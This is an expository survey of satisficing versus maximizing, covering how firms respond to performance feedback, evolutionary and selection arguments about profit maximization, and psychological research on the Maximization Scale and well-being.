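Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) covered 113 studies and attributed many of their conflicting results to differences in the kind of feedback, the firm's response and the setting. Blettner and colleagues later combined 205 studies, with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. They examined responses including search, risk-taking, strategic change and research spending.

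| Performance | Results combined | Average correlation with response | Range covering about 95% of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the aspiration level | 261 | −0.076 | −0.264 to 0.111 |
| Above the aspiration level | 225 | 0.011 | −0.256 to 0.278 |

The negative correlation in the first row means that firms respond more as their performance falls further below the aspiration level. The effect is statistically significant but small, since a correlation of −0.076 accounts for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in responses. The average correlation above the aspiration level isn't significantly different from zero. Greve found nearly the reverse for radio stations and shipbuilders, where performance had its clearest effects above the aspiration level.

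An average near zero could mean that success has no effect, or that it has opposite effects on different firms. Blettner and colleagues also split the results for performance above the aspiration level by sign, and found that the 121 positive ones averaged 0.087 and the 104 negative ones averaged −0.077. These averages don't show that there are two kinds of firm, because splitting any scattered set of results by sign gives one positive and one negative average, even if the true effect is always zero. The wide range in the table is better evidence that responses to success differ.

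The meta-analysis is also weak evidence about the effect of managers' experience. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation was −0.059 in studies that measured the chief executive's experience in the job and −0.110 in the others. Blettner and colleagues conclude that such experience weakens the response to a shortfall. But this comparison doesn't separate experienced executives from inexperienced ones, and the two groups of studies may have differed in many other ways.

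In *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, Marino van Zelst and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results. They combined 263 results from 156 studies and found average effects ranging from −0.106 to 0.055. The effects varied with the aspiration level used, the kind of performance measured, the firm's age and form of ownership, and how turbulent its environment was, so a single average is of little help in predicting what a particular firm will do.

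### Learning from success and failure

In the investment experiment described earlier, a higher target helped people learn which option was best. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* illustrates why with two options. One pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other pays between 0 and 1, with every amount in each range equally likely. The table extends the example to four aspiration levels.

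| Aspiration level | Better option succeeds | Worse option succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two options are easiest to tell apart at an aspiration level of 1, where only the better one ever succeeds. At 1.5 both always fail, so a firm that only counts successes can't learn which is better.

Counting successes can also mislead a firm, because the count leaves out their size. Suppose the target for each product is 10. One product earns 11 every year, while another earns 5 in four years out of five and 60 in the fifth. The firm may drop the second product because it usually misses the target, even though it earns more on average, at 16 a year.

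A firm may drop a product with highly variable results after a few bad years, before it has had a good one. Because highly variable options are more likely to start badly, a firm that learns this way will tend to avoid them, even if its managers don't dislike risk. In 2008, the economist and management researcher Jerker Denrell used a model with risk-neutral managers to show that such learning can produce patterns of choice like those that behavioural theories predict. Some apparent changes in managers' appetite for risk may therefore come from what they have had a chance to learn.

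Luck can also make changes look more effective than they are. Suppose a firm's results vary randomly around the same average every year, whatever its managers do. The managers reorganize after each below-average year and change nothing after each above-average one. The next result will be better three times in four when they reorganize, because a bad year is easy to beat, and worse three times in four when they change nothing. They could easily conclude that reorganizing works and that leaving things alone is dangerous.

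Greve describes a dilemma for managers whose firms miss a target. If they respond to every small shortfall, they will catch real problems early but make many needless changes. If they wait for stronger evidence, they will avoid some of those changes but may miss a problem until it is serious. They can't work out the best balance without knowing how much harm each kind of mistake will do.

### Does a met target bring rest?

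A firm that beats its target has less reason to look for solutions, but it may also have more money to spend. Resources beyond what its present operations require are called slack, and managers can use them to try things they would otherwise find hard to justify. Researchers call this slack search. In Greve's study of shipbuilders, firms with more slack spent more on research, even though high performance by itself reduced research spending.

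These effects can follow one another. Suppose a firm with no reserves spends 10 a year on research when it just meets its target. It spends 2 less in a year when it beats the target by 10, but 1 more for every 10 it holds in reserve. If it beats the target by 10 every year and keeps the money, it spends 8, 9, 10 and 11 over the first four years. Success first lowers the firm's research spending and then raises it, which may be one reason studies of successful firms disagree. If the target rises to match the firm's results, the reserves stop growing, but the firm keeps the slack it has built up.

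Meeting one target can also lead managers to turn to another. In *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) argues that managers attend to their goals one at a time and judge their firm's size against that of other firms. Greve found that general insurers grew more when they were smaller than this standard, especially when their profitability was already satisfactory.

The insurers' second goal also had an aspiration level, so it need not lead to endless growth. Suppose three insurers have sizes of 50, 100 and 150, and any insurer below the average size grows until it reaches the average. When the smallest reaches 100, the average rises to about 117, which leaves two firms below it. They keep growing as the average rises, but level off at 150, the size of the largest. If every firm instead aimed to be 5 percent larger than the average, they could never all be satisfied, and only a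 lack of money or customers would stop them growing.

Firms can also treat round numbers as targets for size. *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue* reports that firms' revenue grows faster as it approaches $100 million a year. Firms that reach this figure get more attention from analysts and the media, attract new institutional investors and pay their executives more. The faster growth didn't seem to reduce profitability, which suggests managers had set goals they could reach without straining the firm. The same argument applies to $500 million and $1 billion, so a firm that reaches one of these targets may have another to aim for.

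In 1959, the economist William Baumol proposed a model of a firm that tries to maximize its revenue, rather than reach a satisfactory size, as long as its profit stays above a minimum. The minimum might be the level below which shareholders would replace the managers.

Suppose a firm can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q*, and each unit costs 40 to make. Its revenue is *q*(100 − *q*) and its profit is *q*(60 − *q*). The table shows what Baumol's firm does at different profit floors.

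| Profit floor | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 800 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 500 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 |

The most profit this firm can make is 900, so with a floor of 900 it must maximize profit. With a floor of 800, it gives up 100 of profit to sell ten more units. If the cost of each unit then falls from 40 to 35, a firm that maximized profit would make 1,056. Baumol's firm instead expands to about 48.5 units and still makes only 800. Someone who saw the same profit in its accounts before and after the cost fell might think the managers were satisficers who were content with 800.

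In this example, the firm has no reason to sell more than 50 units, because cutting the price further would reduce its revenue. Baumol removed this limit by adding advertising, which he assumed could always bring in more revenue. The firm then spends all profit above the floor on advertising, however large its sales already are.

A satisfactory level for one goal therefore doesn't limit what a firm does overall. If every goal has such a level and the firm meets them all, any extra money can stay in the bank or go to the shareholders. But if the firm wants as much as possible of even one thing, the extra money goes there, and easier targets for its other goals leave more to spend on it. An observer can tell these cases apart after an unexpected gain, such as a fall in costs, by tracking where the money goes as well as whether the firm still meets its profit target.

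## Does competition eliminate firms that satisfice?

Many economists have argued that a firm that stops at a satisfactory profit can't survive against rivals that seek more, so they can treat the surviving firms as profit maximizers whatever their managers are thinking. Two works from the early 1950s introduced this argument, but their claims differ.

Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a manager can't know what profit an action will bring, so telling her to maximize profit doesn't tell her what to do. Firms therefore try different things, and some succeed by luck. Firms that make money stay in business, and those that lose money disappear. Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

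Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization earn more and have the money to expand. The others lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep funding them. He concluded that most firms end up behaving as if they maximized profit, even if their managers only follow habits.

Alchian's test is pass or fail, like the pay-off in Simon's house sale, so a satisficer can pass it. But competition can make the test harder to pass. Suppose three bakeries can make a cake for $8, $9 and $10, and each sells it for $11. All three survive. If the bakery with the lowest costs can expand freely, it can sell at just under $9 and take every customer, so the others must cut their costs or close. If it has one oven and can't get another, the price stays near $11 and all three stay in business. Alchian's weaker test leads to Friedman's conclusion only if the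 best firms can grow.

### What selection requires

In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter examined the assumptions behind Friedman's argument. The argument holds only if profitable firms reinvest their profits in growth, firms keep behaving in the same way, and some firms are maximizers to begin with.

Suppose maximizers earn 10 percent a year on their capital, satisficers earn 8 percent, and both reinvest all their profit. If the maximizers start with 1 percent of the industry's capital, they need about 250 years to reach half. If the maximizers' owners instead spend half of their profit, the maximizers grow by only 5 percent a year and their share shrinks.

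Competition can eliminate firms that satisfice only if firms' behaviour persists, because a firm's growth depends on what it did last year. A clothes maker that guessed this year's fashion correctly will have more capital next year, but it may guess worse then. And if no firm maximizes, competition can only make the most profitable satisficers larger.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* adds that prices change as firms grow. A firm that employs many workers may be the most profitable while wages are low. As such firms expand, they bid up wages, and a firm with more machines may become more profitable. Behaviour that is the most profitable in a small firm may therefore not be the most profitable once it is common.

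### Firms that search when profits fall short

Winter named a passage by Simon, quoted by Artinger and colleagues, as a source of inspiration. In it, Simon argued that an organism's goals and environment are enough to predict its behaviour once it has adapted perfectly, but that predicting its behaviour in a rapidly changing environment also requires knowing how it adapts.

Winter and Richard Nelson described such a process for firms in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Their firms keep their routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits fall short, they search for better methods by trying something new or copying others. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, stress that these firms don't maximize in any sense, because Nelson and Winter thought maximizing takes serious skill and computation.

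A simplified example shows how satisficing firms can improve without aiming for the best. Three firms have costs of 8, 9 and 10 per unit, and each is content with a profit of at least 1 per unit. At a price of 11, none searches for a cheaper method. As they reinvest their profits, supply grows and the price falls to 10.50. The third firm now makes only 0.50 per unit, so it searches and copies the cheapest method. When the price falls below 10, the second firm does the same.

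All three now produce at a cost of 8. Even if an untried method that costs 7 exists, they will look for it only if the price falls below 9. New competitors could push it that low. In a market like this, a falling price makes the current result unsatisfactory, as occasional ambition does for a person who learns alone.

Nelson and Winter's work partly supports Friedman. In one of their models, where prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, the retained earnings of profit maximizers grow fastest, and these firms eventually dominate the market.

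### Maximizers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner reached the opposite result by adding bankruptcy. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and the firm fails when its cash reserve runs out. They define profit as the expected value of the owners' total withdrawals, with later withdrawals counting for less than earlier ones.

A manager who maximizes this value pays out nothing until the reserve reaches a ceiling, then pays out any excess. Each extra dollar in reserve reduces the chance of bankruptcy by less than the one before, until the owners would rather have the dollar now. Because the reserve never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will empty it, and such a run is certain to happen given unlimited time.

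Suppose a firm earns an average of 10 a year with a standard deviation of 20, and its investors discount future payments at 5 percent a year. The best ceiling is then about 84. The table compares two firms that each start with 84 in reserve, one following this policy and the other paying a steady 5 a year.

| | Pays out everything above 84 | Pays out 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value to investors | 200 | Less than 100 |
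| Chance of never going bankrupt | 0% | 88% |

The second firm usually survives because it keeps half of its average earnings, so its reserve tends to grow until no plausible run of losses could exhaust it.

Investors would rather own the first firm, but Dutta and Radner argue that the second can still raise money because firms differ in productivity. A very productive firm can offer investors the going rate of return and still have money left over, which its manager can use to build up reserves. In their model, Friedman's argument holds only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to accept less than the maximum.

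New maximizers can keep entering the market, but each eventually fails. The number of firms that never fail keeps growing, so the maximizers' share of all firms approaches zero.

This can take a very long time. The maximizer in the example lasts about 120 years on average. If ten such firms and one that will never fail start up every year, there will eventually be about 1,200 maximizers, and the firms that never fail will need 1,200 years to match that number. Few industries stay the same for that long. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, and a firm with a large pile of cash is an attractive target. They argue that high takeover costs would protect such a firm, and that moderate costs would limit its hoarding without ending it.

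The surviving firms also need not be satisficers. A manager who maximizes her firm's chance of survival rather than its profit may pay no dividends and choose whatever investments make bankruptcy least likely.

### Doing better than the rival

Friedman's argument can fail even without random losses. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms large enough to affect each other's profits. A firm with such market power can give up some profit and hurt its rivals more than itself. Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful, although the firm need not intend any harm.

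Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 13 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm maximizes its profit given what the other sells, each sells 4 units at a price of 5 and earns 16. If the second firm sells 6 units instead and the first still sells 4, the price drops to 3. The second firm then earns 12 and the first earns 8.

The second firm has lowered its own profit, but it now earns more than the first. If the first firm responds by cutting its output to 3, its most profitable choice, the price rises only to 4, and the first firm earns 9 while the second earns 18. So if competition removes the less profitable firm, it removes the one that maximizes profit.

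The argument requires that there be few firms, because one of a thousand sellers hardly affects the others by selling two more units. It also requires that survival depend on relative profit. If survival instead requires positive profit, as in Alchian's test, both firms survive in every case above.

### When every firm wants the average

Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, compares firms across the whole economy instead of within one market. His model economy has many identical markets with two firms each. A firm carries on as before if it earns at least its aspiration level, and experiments if it earns less. In the long run, aspirations must be at least as high as the average profit in the economy, because firms that stay below that average for long face bankruptcy, a takeover or new managers. This is a social aspiration that comes from the capital market instead of from direct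 rivals.

Suppose each of two firms can either show restraint, by keeping its output low and its price high, or compete hard. Each earns 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Competing earns a firm more in the short run whatever the other firm does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each firm's aspiration equals the current average, and a dissatisfied firm tosses a coin to choose between restraint and competition. At the start, both firms show restraint in 1 percent of markets and compete in the rest.

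| Round | Both restrained | One of each | Both competing | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 26% | 50% | 25% | 2.26 |
| 2 | 32% | 37% | 31% | 2.20 |
| 5 | 52% | 27% | 21% | 2.45 |
| 10 | 73% | 15% | 12% | 2.69 |
| 20 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 2.90 |

The few restrained pairs raise average profit just above 1, so every competing pair is dissatisfied. A quarter of these pairs happen to try restraint together, find that they earn 3, and stop experimenting. If only one firm in a pair shows restraint, it earns 0 and keeps experimenting. Average profit can fall for a while, as it does in round 2, but the share of restrained pairs never falls, because those pairs have stopped experimenting. Eventually every pair maximizes its joint profit without any agreement between the firms.

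A maximizer in a restrained pair would compete to earn 5 instead of 3. Dixon's firms don't, because they aren't trying to earn more than 3. Their willingness to settle for the average keeps prices high.

Several assumptions rule out other resting points:

- Some firms must earn more than others at the start. If every pair competes, each firm earns exactly the average of 1 and is satisfied.
- Aspirations must keep up with the average without exceeding what all firms can earn. If they stay at 1, competing pairs never experiment. If firms aspire to 5, the highest profit anyone has made, restrained pairs become dissatisfied too.
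- Experiments must sometimes include restraint. If dissatisfied firms always choose whatever pays best against the other firm's current choice, they always compete. The restrained pairs then stay as they are and all the others end up competing.
- Two firms must not be able to earn more together by behaving differently than by both showing restraint. If a firm earned 10 instead of 5 by competing against a restrained one, the average would rise above 3 and upset the restrained pairs. The economy would settle at an average of 3.25, with both firms restrained in only an eighth of markets and many firms forever experimenting.

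Dixon also simulated firms that could choose among 21 levels of output. They too converged on the joint maximum, but slowly, because two firms experimenting at random have only a 1 in 441 chance of finding it in a given round.

Dixon assumes that firms are identical, and left markets with more than two firms or with new entrants for later work. Entry seems the most serious omission, because profits of 3 would attract newcomers. He also doesn't test satisficers against maximizers. If one firm competes in every round, whatever it earns, its partner is always dissatisfied and keeps tossing the coin. The first firm then earns 5 half of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3, as much as a restrained firm earns. Its partner averages 0.5. Dixon's theorem shows where an economy of satisficers ends up, but not whether they would survive among firms that always compete.

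Whether firms drift toward collusion or fierce competition depends on which firms they compare themselves with. In Dixon's model, they look at the economy's average and drift toward collusion. Dixon contrasts this result with a 1997 model by the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which firms in a single market imitate whichever of them earns most. As in Schaffer's example, the firm that sells more earns more than its rivals, so the others copy it, and output rises until the price only covers costs.

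Rajeeva Karandikar and colleagues (1998) obtained cooperation in a model of two players who don't compare themselves with others. Each player's aspiration follows her own past pay-offs. A player who falls short of her aspiration may switch actions, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Two firms that had long earned 1 would come to expect 1 and stop switching, so the model also includes occasional random shifts in aspirations.

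A small upward shift in aspiration makes a firm that earns 1 dissatisfied, so it experiments, and eventually both firms try restraint together. They then earn 3, far more than they aspired to, so they stay and their aspirations climb to 3. If a later shift leads one of them to compete, both soon earn 1 while still aspiring to nearly 3, so they keep switching until both return to restraint. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shifts are rare, both players cooperate most of the time. Adjustment must be slow because firms that quickly got used to earning 1 would stop looking for anything better.

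### Badly run firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that selection does not work quickly. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Such gaps often last for years.

A lasting gap in efficiency between plants shows that inefficient ones can survive, but not that their managers satisfice. An owner may keep an old machine because a new one would cost more than it would save, which is what a maximizer would do. Or she may want to modernize but not know how.

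Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 management practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets. Higher-scoring firms were more productive and profitable. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak, and among family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

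This fits the selection argument, but competition could have the same effect without eliminating any firms. A manager who sees her profits shrink may start to look for better methods, as firms do in Nelson and Winter's model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time and see whether the weak ones close or improve.

Bloom and colleagues (2013) tested whether better management raises productivity by giving free consulting to a random selection of plants belonging to large textile firms near Mumbai. Productivity at these plants rose 17 percent in the first year compared with the other plants. Many owners had not used the recommended practices because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable.

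These owners had been doing much worse than they could have, but ignorance explains this just as well as contentment does. The two are hard to separate, since a satisfied owner doesn't search and so doesn't learn how she could do better. The experiment counts against one kind of satisficing, in which owners regard every profit above some threshold as equally good. Such owners would have had little reason to change anything, even with free help. But a satisficer who merely stops searching may still accept an improvement that someone brings to her.

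The Indian firms also show why selection can be weak. Tariffs kept out foreign competition, and owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a well-run firm could grow only as far as its family could supervise it. Winter's first condition, that profits lead to growth, was therefore only weakly met.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) studied how firms changed after many American states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder. Protected firms paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a "quiet life" to building an empire.

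Because states passed their laws at different times, the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple difference between protected and unprotected firms. The result also looks more like satisficing than the other findings do, since managers who only want acceptable results have no reason to close or build plants. But a manager who enjoys peace may instead be maximizing her own well-being, giving up profit for as much peace as she can get without losing her job. Lower profits alone can't show which kind of manager she is.

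### Used-car dealers

To identify satisficing, researchers need to observe a firm's decision rule as well as its results. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) tracked German dealers' online prices for two BMW models over 15 months. They concluded that 97 percent of 628 dealers used an aspiration-level rule, in which the asking price is the aspiration level.

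| Rule | Share of dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price at regular intervals | 51% | 64% |
| Cut the price at shrinking intervals | 27% | 31% |
| Never change the price | 19% | 3% |
| Unclassified | 3% | 2% |

The 97 percent includes dealers who never changed a price. Only 78 percent of dealers lowered their aspiration levels, but they sold nearly all of the cars. The study observed only about four cars for each dealer who seemed never to change a price, so some of these dealers may have sold their cars before the first cut was due.

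A typical dealer first priced a car near the middle of the range for matching cars, then cut the price by about 3 percent after a month if the car hadn't sold. Cuts made up 97 percent of all price changes. In interviews with 55 dealers, 88 percent said they reconsidered prices at fixed intervals.

A seller who maximizes also lowers her acceptance price as a deadline approaches or as she learns that demand is weak, so the dealers' price cuts don't by themselves show that they satisfice. Their pricing of identical cars is better evidence that they follow a simple rule. For 14 percent of cars, the same dealer offered a matching car at a different price on the same day, usually because one had been for sale longer. If a dealer has learned from a month without a buyer that €25,000 is too much for one car, she should ask less for the matching car too. A dealer who applies the rule to each car separately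 doesn't use that information.

The rule seems to suit the market. Dealers held prices for about 3 percent less time for each additional competitor in their region, which makes sense because more offers let them learn faster. But local conditions and the characteristics of dealers and their cars together explained only about 8 percent of the variation in how long they held prices.

Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated that the rule earned an average profit of 18 percent per car, compared with 7 percent for the strategy in a standard model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, some customers buy the cheapest car and others don't compare prices, so sellers do best by setting prices at random. The estimate uses the last advertised price instead of the sale price, and it relies on a guess at the most any customer would pay. Beating one theoretical strategy also doesn't show that the rule is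 the best available.

Competition hasn't eliminated this simple rule, but it may not have been able to, because selection can't favour maximizers over rule-followers if nearly every dealer follows the rule.

Varian's model still predicted how the market as a whole behaved. As the number of matching cars on offer rose, average prices rose and became more spread out, as the model predicts if dealers set prices at random. The dealers plainly didn't set them that way, since random prices would go up about as often as down, and theirs did not. Friedman would have counted the correct prediction as a success, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular car will be cheaper next month learns more from the dealer's pricing rule.

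## Are some people maximizers and others satisficers?

Competition might drive out firms that settle for less than the best, but people who do so face no such threat, so they can go on choosing in different ways. Simon thought that nearly everyone satisfices, but the psychologist Barry Schwartz and his colleagues proposed that some people maximize. If this difference is a lasting trait, a satisficer should remain one from year to year and from one kind of choice to another.

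### The Maximization Scale

In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) measured the difference with a questionnaire. People rate 13 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and the average is their score on the Maximization Scale. The statements include "I never settle for second best" and "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend." Another is about checking other radio stations even when fairly satisfied with the current one. Five more statements measure how prone people are to regret.

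The researchers gave the questionnaire to 655 students and 1,092 other adults, most of them nurses and other health workers. People with higher scores were more prone to regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depressed (0.34) and less happy (−0.25). The link with happiness is modest, accounting for about 6 percent of the differences in happiness between people. That correlation ranged from −0.10 to −0.34 across the separate samples.

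Scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62, with a median of 3.85 and a mean of 3.88. These figures give no sign of two distinct kinds of people. If researchers divide a sample at the median, someone who scores 3.9 counts as a maximizer and someone who scores 3.8 counts as a satisficer, though they hardly differ.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute maximizers' unhappiness to what they need to know to judge a choice. A satisficer can compare a meal or a salary with her own standard, but a maximizer has to know whether a better one was available. She can rarely find that out, so she may look at what other people got. Among 401 of the students, high scorers did report comparing themselves with others more often. New options also make the maximizer's task harder, while a satisficer who has already found something good enough can ignore them.

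Regret seems to be part of the explanation. When the researchers took regret into account, the link between maximizing and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08, and the link with depression from 0.34 to 0.19. But a survey can't show whether maximizing or unhappiness came first. One of the 13 statements describes often fantasizing about a quite different life, and an unhappy person has reason to agree with that regardless of how they make choices.

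### Better jobs, less satisfaction

If maximizers search harder, they should at least get better results. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students at 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs during their final year. In November, the students rated 11 of the scale's statements, this time from 1 to 9. They reported on their search then and again in February and May. The table compares students who scored in the upper half with those who scored in the lower half.

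| | Upper half ("maximizers") | Lower half ("satisficers") |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1–9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November (1–9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (1–9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximizers had salaries 20 percent higher than the satisficers' but were less satisfied with their jobs. The gap in satisfaction was only about a third of a standard deviation, and both groups were fairly pleased with their jobs.

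Part of the pay gap reflects other differences between the students. After adjusting for sex, age, university rank, subject and grades, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on the scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the upper half scored about 1.7 points above the average student in the lower half, which would make the adjusted gap roughly $4,500, or 12 percent.

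The study didn't adjust for the job's city or industry. A salary of $44,000 in an expensive city may buy less than $37,000 in a cheap one, so a preference for expensive cities could lead to both higher pay and lower satisfaction. The students may also have wanted different things. Someone who looks for the most interesting work is also trying to get the best, but her salary won't show it. Although 548 students began the study, the analyses of salary and satisfaction cover only about 125.

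The high scorers already felt worse in November, when they were just starting to look. Iyengar and colleagues considered whether these students were simply unhappier people. Even after accounting for mood in November, the researchers found that students who fantasized about other jobs, or wished they had pursued more options, were less satisfied. This is some evidence that dwelling on alternatives matters, but wishing for more options is also a way of being dissatisfied with the option chosen.

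The psychologist Evan Polman has suggested another reason for maximizers' unhappiness. People who try more things get more good results and more bad ones, and the bad ones affect them more. Someone who applies for twice as many jobs can expect twice as many offers and twice as many rejections. This may be true elsewhere, but it doesn't explain the higher salaries in the job study, where maximizing scores didn't predict how many interviews or offers students received. High scorers relied more on career offices, rankings, family and classmates, which partly accounted for their higher pay.

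### Three things in one score

The Maximization Scale combines traits that don't always occur together. Three of its statements concern high standards, six concern looking for alternatives and four concern difficulty in deciding. Suppose one person has high standards and decides fairly easily, rating the statements about standards 6, those about alternatives 4 and those about difficulty 2. Another has low standards but finds deciding hard, and rates them 2, 4 and 5. Both score 3.85, the median in the original samples.

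The statement that sounds most like maximizing, "I never settle for second best", had a correlation of only 0.25 with the rest of the scale. A statement about struggling to pick a video to rent had a correlation of 0.46. In *Are maximizers really unhappy* (2008), Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse objected that many of the statements depart from the idea of pursuing the best option. They built a new scale that mostly concerns high standards.

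After analysing answers from more than 5,000 people, Nenkov and colleagues shortened the original scale to six statements. They kept its approach but scored its three parts separately. Turner and colleagues left out high standards and added a separate measure of satisficing. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) compares 11 scales, including these. The links between maximizing and well-being depend heavily on what each scale measures.

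| Scale | Part | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Nenkov and colleagues (2008) | High standards | More regret, but no link with happiness, depression or life satisfaction |
| | Searching for alternatives | More regret, lower life satisfaction |
| | Difficulty deciding | More regret and depression, lower life satisfaction |
| Diab and colleagues (2008) | Mostly high standards | More regret, but no link with life satisfaction |
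| Turner and colleagues (2012) | Searching for alternatives | No link with happiness or optimism |
| | Difficulty deciding | Less happiness and optimism |
| | Satisficing | More happiness and optimism |

Difficulty deciding is associated with unhappiness on both scales that measure it, but high standards are not. The original total score therefore made maximizers look unhappy partly because it counted people who find choosing painful as maximizers. Their unhappiness is little evidence of whether aiming for the best is bad for anyone.

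The two scales give different results for searching, perhaps because their statements describe different habits. Nenkov and colleagues asked whether people changed radio stations or looked for better jobs even when they were already satisfied. One of Turner and colleagues' statements describes searching until one finds an item that meets one's expectations, which is what a satisficer does. Searching may be harmful only when it continues past that point.

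Turner and colleagues' satisficing scale has a similar problem. One of its statements is "Good things happen even when things don't go right at first." Optimists will agree with that, so the scale's link with optimism shows very little about satisficing.

### Wanting the best and searching for it

In 2015 Dalal and colleagues cut Diab's scale from nine statements to seven, removing two about considering all the options. They defined maximizers as people unwilling to lower their standards. But someone who won't lower her standards can still satisfice, for example by looking as long as it takes to find a flat with a garden and then renting the first one she finds.

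Cheek and Schwartz make much the same objection, and propose that maximizing has two components, the goal of choosing the best and the strategy of seeking out and comparing many alternatives. They treat regret and difficulty deciding as possible causes or results of maximizing, not parts of it. Researchers can then ask whether maximizing leads to regret without including regret in the definition of maximizing.

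On their definition, a maximizer needs both components, so someone who wants the best washing machine but just buys the one a consumer magazine rates highest isn't a maximizer. Economists tie maximizing less closely to effort and could count this person as one, since reading the magazine may be the most efficient way to find the best machine.

The available scales don't fit the proposal perfectly either. Cheek and Schwartz recommend Dalal and colleagues' scale for measuring the goal, but a demanding satisficer could agree with its statement about having the highest standards for oneself. A 2015 scale by Misuraca and colleagues has an item closer to Simon's idea of satisficing: "In choosing between alternatives, I stop at the first that works for me."

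The largest review of the evidence on well-being is *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 683 results from 108 papers and 47,245 people. It examined when maximizers' deficit in well-being is larger or smaller. As the researchers expected, the deficit was smaller when people could focus on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. They also expected simpler choices to reduce it, but only some of their tests supported this. These mixed results are a problem for the view that maximizers are unhappy because they have too many options.

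Aiming for the best (the goal) and searching for alternatives (the strategy) also seem to have different effects on well-being. *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making*, a study of South Korean adults, cites a meta-analysis in which searching for alternatives had a negative link with well-being, while aiming for the best had a weaker link that was sometimes positive. The meta-analysis also found that maximizing in general was worse for life satisfaction than for people's sense of meaning.

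There are exceptions even for searching. The Korean study itself links maximizing strategies in love and work to higher life satisfaction, through the meaning people find in their choices. *When “good enough” is not good enough* (Silber, Hoffmann and Belli, 2024) reports that maximizing benefits financial well-being. Whether people can change their minds may also matter. Cheek and Schwartz describe a 2015 study by Rebecca Shiner in which maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied after reversible ones, at least in the short term.

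### Do high scorers search more?

A scale that sorts people into maximizers and satisficers should predict when they stop looking. According to Cheek and Schwartz, several studies found that people who scored higher on maximizing considered more options and spent more time deciding. In one of these studies, by Dar-Nimrod and colleagues, they also gave up more resources to have more options to choose from.

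The job study gives weaker support. At universities outside the top 15, the median student in the upper half expected to apply for 20 jobs, and the median student in the lower half expected to apply for 10. At the top 15, both expected to apply for 30. These were plans, so the students may have applied for more or fewer jobs.

A satisficer with a high standard may search more than a maximizer, so searching widely doesn't prove that someone is maximizing. A buyer who would accept only one coat in twenty looks at twenty on average, while a maximizer whose only nearby shop has ten coats looks at ten. To tell satisficers from maximizers, researchers need to know whether a person keeps looking after finding something that meets her standard, which the New York experiments with sums tried to establish.

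The same problem affects studies that use records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) measured people's maximizing strategy from their 2022 records on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. Maximizers were more likely to abandon a purchase and to regret one they made, and they again maximized more the second time. Using records avoids relying on people's descriptions of themselves, but a demanding satisficer who finds nothing good enough also looks at many products and leaves without buying.

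Regret can separate maximizers from satisficers better than the amount of search does. Cheek and Schwartz cite an experiment by Huang and Zeelenberg in which everyone got a better result than expected. Maximizers still felt regret if other people's choices had turned out better, while satisficers were happy whatever the others got. One would expect this if satisficers compare results with their own aspiration level and maximizers compare them with the best available. However, the experiment does not show when either group stops searching, only how they judge results.

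### Is it a trait?

People's scores are fairly stable over several months. Schwartz and colleagues report that 102 undergraduates answered the scale four times over nine months, and that their first scores correlated with the later ones at 0.81, 0.82 and 0.73. They wanted larger samples and longer intervals before drawing firm conclusions. Cheek and Schwartz cite research by Simonson and Sela suggesting that maximizing is somewhat heritable.

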